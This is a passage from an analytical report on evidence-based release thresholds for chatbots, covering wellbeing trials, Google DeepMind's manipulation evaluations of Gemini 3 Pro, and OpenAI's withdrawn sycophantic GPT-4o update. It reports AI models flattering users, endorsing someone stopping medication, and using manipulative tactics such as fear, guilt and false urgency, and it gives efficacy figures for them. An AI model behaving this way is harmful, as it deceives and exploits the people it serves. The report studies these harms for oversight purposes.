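*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that isolated one property of a model. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open-weights model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and talked about themselves. The researchers had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

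When conversations ended, people who had the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale than people who had the colder ones. They were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. But the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

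That result is precise, but it doesn't rule out a large number of injuries. Suppose emotional health follows a bell curve, and people count as ill if they are more than two standard deviations below the average. A uniform drop of 0.05 standard deviations, the worst value inside the interval, would add about 280,000 ill people for every 100 million users. The average could also hide severe harm to a few people. If one user in 1,000 got worse by three standard deviations, the average would move by only 0.003 standard deviations.

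Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder about parting from the model while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early signal of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. A trial of 2,000 people is large enough to detect an effect that common, but the pattern is not a diagnosis of illness.

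Researchers can also measure AI's effects by taking it away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 services. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and that group also met more people in person. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey.

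Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3, three times the effect they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise, but small effects from trials of this size often shrink when other researchers repeat the trials. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, which may have influenced their answers. The extension blocked every major assistant at once, so the trial measured the effect of AI assistants in general, whereas a release decision requires an estimate of the marginal effect of one model.

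Smaller trials are more likely to miss a real effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. It found no overall effect on social health. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has 80% power only for effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would usually miss an effect the size of Zhao's. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot.

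The next table applies the rule of three to these trials, assuming that no chatbot user suffered a given severe harm and that the researchers would have noticed if one had. For Zhao's trial, it includes only the one-day group, who kept using AI for most of the period.

| Trial | Chatbot users who finished | Length | Rate that zero cases would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Above 1 in 330 |
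| Kirk and colleagues | About 1,800 | 4 weeks | Above 1 in 600 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 237 | 2 weeks | Above 1 in 80 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | About 90 | 21 days | Above 1 in 30 |

Even the largest trial is more than 100 times too small to rule out a harm that strikes one user in 100,000.

### Slow harms and fast releases

Recruiting more people does not help if the harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. A trial of 300,000 people who use a chatbot for four weeks covers the same total time as a trial of about 23,000 people who use it for a year. But if an illness typically begins after six months of use, the four-week trial will detect almost no cases.

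Some evidence suggests that such delays are realistic. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts of mental health harm that users or people close to them linked to chatbots. Among the accounts that recorded length of use, the median was 12 months. The accounts can't provide a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm, and long use before an illness doesn't prove that the use caused it. But they are a good reason to doubt that four weeks is enough. The Flourish trial, apparently the longest randomised trial of this kind, lasted six weeks.

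Public discussion can provide an earlier signal. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analysed posts on a Reddit forum and found that those about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o and long before the issue reached wide public attention. The number of posts doesn't measure how many people were harmed, and some posts described using ChatGPT for support, but a company could have treated the trend as a reason to start a proper study.

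Models change faster than such studies can finish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Updates to a single product can be just as frequent. The two versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI compared in its figures on distress date from 15 August and 3 October 2025, seven weeks apart.

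A four-week trial fits into seven weeks only if recruitment, analysis and the final decision take three weeks or less. In practice they take much longer. Zhao's team collected its last data in July 2026 and published in November, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second report on the OpenAI and MIT trial, appeared in August, about 17 months after the first. Companies could move faster than academics because they already have the users and the data. But a company that completed a one-year study of each model before releasing it would have to give up frequent releases.

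Studying a property that many models share is more practical, because the trial doesn't have to be repeated for every release. Kirk's team measured how the effects changed as they made a model warmer, and found that attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. The team then scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same property. The models had become more relationship-seeking over time, and the median 2025 model was fairly close to the level with the strongest effects. A developer could score a new model this way within hours and use the earlier trial to predict its effect on users. The prediction might be wrong, because the trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, and people may respond differently to a more capable model.

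### When a proxy misleads

Scores for warmth, loneliness and dependence are proxy measures. Relying on them is risky because a proxy can improve while the outcome that matters gets worse.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which ran from 1986 to 1989 with more than 1,700 heart attack patients, more patients died on drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats than on a placebo. The drugs had seemed likely to save lives because patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. But drugs of this type can also provoke dangerous heart rhythms, and counting suppressed beats does not capture that risk.

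The extra heartbeats did predict death, so they were a reasonable proxy, but it was a mistake to assume that anything that reduced them would also reduce deaths. Similarly, lonely or dependent users may be more likely to become ill, but a model that lowers their loneliness or dependence scores won't necessarily prevent illness. It might lower dependence scores by being less pleasant to talk to, and also become worse at directing a suicidal user to help.

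Proxies have already given conflicting results in the chatbot trials. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence, so a cut-off on the loneliness score could have blocked a design that a cut-off on the dependence score would have favoured. In Zhao's trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness but did not improve general wellbeing.

Users' approval is a particularly poor guide to slow harms. In Kirk's trial, people at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. Ratings from a single conversation, including the thumbs-up that companies collect, would have overstated how much people liked the warmer versions in the long run. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel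 more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested AI that flatters users by affirming their views. Most participants preferred it when given a choice, because it made them feel understood. Yet over three weeks its users became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

To find out whether a dependence score predicts harm, researchers would have to record it in a large group and follow the same people long enough to see who becomes ill. They would also need to check that when a change to a model moves the score, the rate of illness moves with it. Long studies lose participants, and even in Zhao's short trial, only 442 of the original 625 answered the survey two weeks after the break ended. If the most isolated users were the least likely to come back, the remaining sample would make the product look safer than it is.

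A developer could still use an unproven score as a warning. If a new model clearly raises dependence in a four-week trial, the developer could delay its release while researchers investigate. The developer would lose a few weeks or months of sales, and could reverse the decision. Treating a good score as proof of safety would be much riskier, and doctors made that mistake with the heart drugs.

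## Can a limit be set on a model's power to manipulate people?

Google DeepMind has made the clearest attempt so far to base a release threshold on studies of people. It tests whether talking with a model changes what participants believe and what they do with their money, and uses the results to judge whether the model has reached a written threshold for manipulative ability. OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, has no such threshold and doubts that tests before release are the best way to control this risk.

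### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the level on 22 September 2025 in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Version 3.1, published in April as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the level and labels it "exploratory". A model reaches the level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes situations. It must also be reasonable to expect these changes to add harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

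A company can still release a model that reaches the level, but it first has to develop safeguards, such as monitoring accounts or training the model to refuse certain requests, and test how well they work. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body has to accept before the model's external release. That body may consider rival models, and can conclude that the release would add little risk if another company already offers an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards.

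The framework also recommends security measures to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing the model. It doesn't recommend stricter measures because harm from manipulation develops fairly slowly and society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria for tracked risks, slow, reparable harm is a reason to set no threshold. Google DeepMind does set a threshold, but recommends less strict security for this kind of harm.

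Version 3.1 added lower levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. These levels apply when the possible harm is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the lower levels but criticised the framework for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. The framework also doesn't specify who can block a release, or what happens when people inside the company disagree. The manipulation threshold therefore has two of a threshold's four parts, a measure and an action, but its cut-off is vague and its decision-maker is unnamed.

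### The test of Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* described a test of a new model against the level. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot. The company had instructed the chatbot to win them over to one position and given it a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers asked whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

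On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did, with no significant difference between the two models. Google DeepMind reported that the results were not close to its alert threshold, which it sets below the level itself. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level and was acceptable to release.

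The comparison with the flashcards is more informative than the comparison between models, because a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between two chatbots. Suppose 45% of people changed their minds after talking to the old model and 50% after talking to the new one. A reliable test would need about 1,560 people for each model, according to the sample-size formula used for rare harms. That is more than twice the number in the whole study.

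Comparing each model only with the last one could also miss a gradual increase in manipulation. Each release could be slightly more manipulative than the one before, and every comparison could still find "no significant difference". The flashcards guard against this as long as the company keeps using similar ones.

The company also simulated conversations in which a second chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. This increase did not affect the verdict, because the level concerns how well a model could manipulate people if someone misused it. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that the extra tactics made the model more effective, and promised to keep monitoring them.

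### Nine experiments in three countries

The company published a much larger set of experiments on Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reported nine studies with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. In each country, one study covered public policy, one finance and one health.

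In the policy studies, participants considered a national issue, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition in public. They could then sign a petition and give up part of a $3 bonus (or the local equivalent) to support a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake an extra bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

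The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. In the first, participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the second, the model had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. In the third, participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

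Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how much more often people changed their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model than after reading the cards. Propensity is how often the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make users doubt their own perception.

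The table gives some of the efficacy results as percentages calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the view that the model or the cards promoted.

| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model told only to persuade | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
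| Policy: donated money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had its largest effect in finance. It also shifted opinions on policy. People who talked to it were more likely to sign a petition, but the increase in donations was too small to rule out chance. In health, only the model with manipulative instructions changed more people's minds than the cards did, and neither version significantly affected what people did with their money.

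Those differences may come from the chatbot and the study design, rather than from people being easier to manipulate about money than about health. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious on medical topics. The cards also worked unusually well in the health studies, where the researchers presented them as reviews from other users, so the chatbot looked less manipulative than it would have against weaker cards.

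Results also varied by country. Of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up money, even though fewer of them became more convinced of a view they already leaned towards. The UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 comparisons listed in the paper. However, all these comparisons combined people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks but are weaker evidence that the model is more manipulative in one country than another. They are still a good reason not to apply a result from British volunteers to the whole world.

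### Manipulation and persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion offers facts and arguments that the person can examine and reject. The efficacy results can't separate the two, because someone who changes sides counts the same whether the cause was a good argument or fear, so the researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy".

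Comparing the two versions of the model shows roughly how much the manipulative instructions added. On policy and finance, they raised the share of people who changed sides by only about three percentage points, which could easily be chance. On health, the difference was about 14 points and highly significant, even though the model was least effective there overall. Finance would therefore be the first domain to exceed a threshold for total influence, while health would be the first to exceed one for the effect of manipulative instructions. Even the second measure is imperfect, because participants also found the health chatbot more knowledgeable and helpful when it had those instructions.

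How often a model used manipulative tactics also did not predict well how effective it was. In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained a tactic when the model had manipulative instructions, compared with 8.8% when it did not, yet the two versions were about equally effective. People were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and a model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

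The weak link between propensity and efficacy matters for release decisions. If the number of tactics predicted changes in belief, a developer could count them automatically in simulated conversations instead of recruiting thousands of people for every model. The automatic count also has problems. Although the second language model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. The model and experts agreed only slightly on a small sample of the difficult cases.

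High efficacy isn't harmful in itself. Earlier experiments that Akbulut and colleagues cite found that AI models persuaded people mainly by giving them many relevant facts, and that models could persuade better than people paid to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

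This is strong evidence of a capability that a fraudster or propagandist would want. But a person who gives to a good charity after hearing accurate facts has not been harmed. A threshold set at "more persuasive than an expert" would block the release of a model that talks people out of conspiracy theories as well as one that talks them into scams.

The money tests have a similar problem. A changed decision shows that the model has influence, but a developer needs further evidence to call the result harmful. In the finance studies, participants could keep an extra $1 or stake it, and a staked dollar would become $2, stay at $1 or fall to 50 cents. If the three results were equally likely, a staked dollar would return about $1.17 on average, so staking it would be sensible for many people. The researchers had also told the model to promote the stable fund to some participants, which might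 have been good advice.

### What number would count as crossing the level?

Google DeepMind's definition contains no number, and the text of the Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't give one for the alert threshold. The company's cyber level isn't numerical either, but the report gives some idea of how close the model came to it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the cyber alert threshold. It solved none of 13 more realistic challenges from start to finish, which helped convince the company that it was still below the level. For manipulation, readers learn only that the results were not close to the alert threshold.

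One possible measure from the experiments is the odds ratio. In the finance studies, 327 people changed sides after talking to the manipulative model and 175 did not, so the odds of changing sides were 1.87. Among people who read the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The ratio was 2.10 for policy and 1.42 for health.

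If the company had set the cut-off at 3, Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed it in finance and stayed below it elsewhere, so the company would also need a rule for mixed results. Because most people use a general-purpose model for many things, blocking a release when the model crosses the cut-off in any high-stakes domain would make more sense than averaging across domains. The finance result would still be uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 4.51. The company would have to decide in advance whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must exceed 3. It would also have to fix the text of the cards in advance, because otherwise it could bring a model below the cut-off by writing better cards.

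A cut-off like this would be practical, but passing it wouldn't by itself show that a model could manipulate people at "severe scale". Suppose a campaign invited a million opponents of a policy to talk to the manipulative model. If they all accepted and responded like the participants, roughly 180,000 more of them would change sides than if they had read the cards, which could swing a close referendum. But the participants were paid to finish the conversation. If only 1% of the million accepted, the figure would fall to about 1,800. The researchers also measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so some people might soon have changed back.

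The same odds ratio could correspond to harms that differ a hundredfold, depending on how many people a campaign can reach and how long its effects last. Cyber thresholds have the same weakness, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind still set them. A developer could likewise set a provisional threshold for manipulation and revise it as evidence arrives. It would have to accept that a model over the threshold might turn out to be fairly harmless.

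Research ethics also limits what the tests can show. Akbulut and colleagues ruled out causing real harm to participants, so they used invented products and small bonuses. No acceptable experiment could observe a model ruining people financially or persuading them to give up medical treatment, so someone will always have to judge how far small effects in a study predict large ones outside it. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, King (2026) warns that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. She writes that the company is looking for ethical ways to study more sensitive conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to test audio, video and images as well as text.

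### OpenAI's preference for monitoring

xAI also tests for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as one of three dangerous capabilities that the company assesses, along with cyber ability and help with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI takes a different approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on new AI laws, covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical to nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each of the first three, it describes three tiers of increasing capability. Under the heading for manipulation there are no tiers, only a statement that the company's approach is still exploratory. OpenAI adds that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

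OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, in which a group might use a model to write thousands of posts for fake accounts. Google DeepMind's studies don't cover that use because they test only direct conversations between a person and the model. A model with an average score in those conversations could still be very useful to a propaganda team that needs cheap text in 40 languages. Investigators who watch how customers use the model have a better chance of noticing such a team.

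Monitoring is less useful against manipulation in private conversation, where the user may not know that anything is wrong. It also begins only after people have access to the model, and OpenAI doesn't state how much manipulation its investigators would have to find before it restricted or withdrew the model. The framework commits OpenAI to withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't describe what an unacceptable risk of manipulation would be.

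Calling the field exploratory doesn't fully explain the gap. OpenAI wrote three tiers for loss of control, though it describes most of them as exploratory. Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation level exploratory, and has tested a model against it with hundreds of people. OpenAI could have written a provisional tier for manipulation and continued to rely mainly on monitoring.

### What the EU Code asks for

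The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks them to define tiers for each systemic risk, meaning severe, large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, though developers may also use how the model tends to behave or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the developer knows in advance what would change its decision. Developers can use other criteria for some risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for harmful manipulation, which is one of four risks that every developer following the Code's safety rules must assess.

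Google DeepMind's manipulation level fits most of this description. It concerns a capability, and the company has concluded that Gemini 3 Pro is below it. The level is probably measurable too, if that means the developer must have tests whose results could show that a model has reached it. Google DeepMind has such tests and an alert threshold. Requiring the level to contain a number is a less sensible reading, since it would also exclude OpenAI's cyber tiers. Publishing the alert threshold would make Google DeepMind's case much stronger, because outsiders could then check its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro.

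OpenAI's document appears not to meet the Code's expectations, because it doesn't define a tier that a model could be measured against. OpenAI calls the document a public summary of the fuller framework that the Code requires, so it may have given regulators more detail. If it hasn't, its preference for monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because the Code expects developers to define tiers as well as monitor released models.

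The AI Act defines the harm more narrowly. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, it bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The researchers kept their own experiments below that level of harm. They counted small changes in belief and behaviour because small harms to many people could add up to a large one. A developer that waited for proof of significant harm could get it only after release, when its own users had been harmed.

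## Has evidence about users' wellbeing stopped a launch?

OpenAI has withdrawn an update to ChatGPT because of how the chatbot responded to users, and has postponed a feature after its own advisers warned about users' mental health. Neither decision seems to have been based on a cut-off the company set in advance. An outside group has since applied its own pass mark to ChatGPT, and OpenAI has published a test that could be used to set another.

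### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples from users. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication. In another, it insisted after an hour's conversation that the user was a divine messenger.

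The cause was how OpenAI trained the update. During training, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

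Before the launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on stored questions without real users, generally looked good. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said it felt "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

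OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the mistake understandable. He estimates that OpenAI was checking hundreds of signals, and thinks researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. New models often behave a little oddly, and it can be hard to say what is wrong. If testers felt uneasy about most updates, their unease about this one would be weak evidence of a problem.

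But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well whether or not it was good for people. The testers were judging whether the model behaved as intended under the Model Spec, so their doubts deserved more weight than its popularity. OpenAI could easily have kept the previous version running for another week while staff worked out what felt wrong.

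After the launch, OpenAI monitored the model for two days. By Sunday 27 April, the update was clearly behaving badly. To limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt that night, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

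OpenAI reversed the launch based on user feedback and signs of how the model was behaving, and its account includes no count of people harmed. The company needed much less evidence than a clinical study would provide.

### The promise to block launches

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

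Under this promise, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. However, OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, how serious their objection must be, or who decides. It could launch a model over a tester's objection and still claim to have kept its promise, because it had judged the objection too weak.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has kept the part of its promise about deception and reliability, because it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over such problems. It is harder to confirm that the promise has ever led OpenAI to hold back a model because of its effect on users' wellbeing. Georgetown Law pointed out in a July 2025 brief that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes for sycophancy or arranged for outsiders to verify them. It also asked what score a model needed before OpenAI would deploy it.

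The scores OpenAI has announced since then have mostly improved, including those for the October 2025 update to GPT-5, on which it worked with more than 170 mental health experts. A year later, Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, roughly 99% of replies from OpenAI's newer models complied with its safety policies, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

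Independent testing also found progress. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an evaluation of 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. The evaluation simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but some still responded poorly when a user raised suicide through creative writing or roleplay.

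These improvements don't show whether OpenAI would keep its promise, because a developer has little reason to block a model that does better than the last one. A model that improves on most measures but gets worse on wellbeing, as the April update did, would be a harder test. To check whether OpenAI kept its promise in such a case, an outsider would need to know the model's wellbeing score, the lowest score the company would accept, and what it decided. The same information from Anthropic would show whether its wellbeing tests can stop a release. Transluce's comparison can rank the two companies' models, but it can't show the score at which either company would hold one back.

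### The postponement of adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI announced an "adult mode" that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. It hoped to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. In January, members of its advisory council on wellbeing warned that users might become emotionally attached to the chatbot and that children might gain access. One of them feared that, without strong safeguards, the chatbot could become a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI then delayed the launch, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

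The advisers' warnings were only part of the reason. People familiar with the discussions also mentioned competing product priorities and unresolved technical problems. The most concrete problem was the age-estimation system, which at one stage of testing mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. OpenAI estimated internally that roughly 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, about 12 million of them could have entered adult mode.

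By late March, OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI's Adult mode for ChatGPT may have been shelved indefinitely* (Shrivastava, 2026). Employees and investors had reportedly questioned whether the feature was worth the ethical and reputational risk, and some investors thought the extra use it would bring did not justify the danger of emotional dependence. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, still described the project as having no launch date.

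Adult mode is the clearest case so far in which concern for wellbeing helped stop a launch before the public could use the product. But that concern rested on expert opinion rather than a study of users. The lack of solid research on how erotic chats affect people was reportedly one reason for caution. By contrast, OpenAI went ahead with its April 2025 launch without a measurement of sycophancy.

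The two decisions also differed commercially. Users liked the April update, and it was already finished. Some investors opposed adult mode and staff had other work to do, so waiting was easier. These reports don't show whether the advisers would have prevailed if the business case had been strong.

The age-prediction error would be the easiest part of this episode to turn into a launch threshold. OpenAI could have promised not to launch until the system mistook fewer than 1% of minors for adults, but that would still let in about a million children a week. A stricter system would mistake more adults for children and make them prove their age.

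### An outside pass mark for ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, and it repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. In October, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an Unacceptable Risk, the worst of the nonprofit's five ratings.

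Unlike OpenAI's promise, this assessment used a numerical threshold. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* identifies five "Red Line" harms: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and beliefs that have lost touch with reality. The current minimum for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis is 95%. The group doesn't require perfection, because people also miss things, but it sets the minimum high because one miss can be fatal. ChatGPT for Teens fell below 95% on three of the five harms.

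Experts rate each harm by its likelihood and severity, and a severe harm can get the worst rating even if it is infrequent. The number does not automatically determine the overall rating.

To test how ChatGPT responded to a crisis, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows the share of replies to those 201 prompts that included each kind of help.

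| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the three above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

If the 95% bar applied to the row for any resource, it would allow 10 misses in 201 prompts, and ChatGPT for Teens missed about 52. The fall from 77% to 74% in that row is small enough to be chance, but the drop in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm.

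Other results were better. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. Replies about substance use named a hotline 58% of the time, up from 4%.

A launch decision based on these mixed results would depend heavily on the choice of measure. ChatGPT for Teens nearly reached 95% for involving a trusted adult but fell far short of it for hotlines. The decision would also depend on whether the developer used a fixed bar or compared the new version with the old one. Both versions fail a fixed bar of 95% for any resource, so blocking the launch would have left teenagers with a product that also missed the bar. In a comparison, the new version did better on trusted adults and the old version did better on hotlines.

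A model could also easily pass a bar that covers only detection by referring every user to a crisis resource. The experts thought that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT for Teens provided one for 27 of them. Teenagers who see a hotline number in every reply may stop noticing it. A developer that adopted the 95% bar would also need a limit on needless referrals.

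The number of prompts matters too. If a category contained 40 prompts, a product could miss two and still reach 95%. A product with a true detection rate of only 90% would pass about 22% of the time, while one with a true rate of 97% would fail about 12% of the time.

### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI rejected the findings. It told Marketplace that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) reported a related objection that technical errors had kept some safety features from activating.

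The dispute is about alerts to parents. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and had testers write explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that the accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, then added this requirement to its help pages. Common Sense Media then found that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not.

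OpenAI is right that accounts linked for less than three hours cannot show whether alerts work as designed. The other accounts are still informative, even if there were very few of them. If alerts worked 95% of the time and failed independently, the chance that two accounts would both produce none would be one in 400. But the failures may not have been independent, because a single technical fault could have affected every account.

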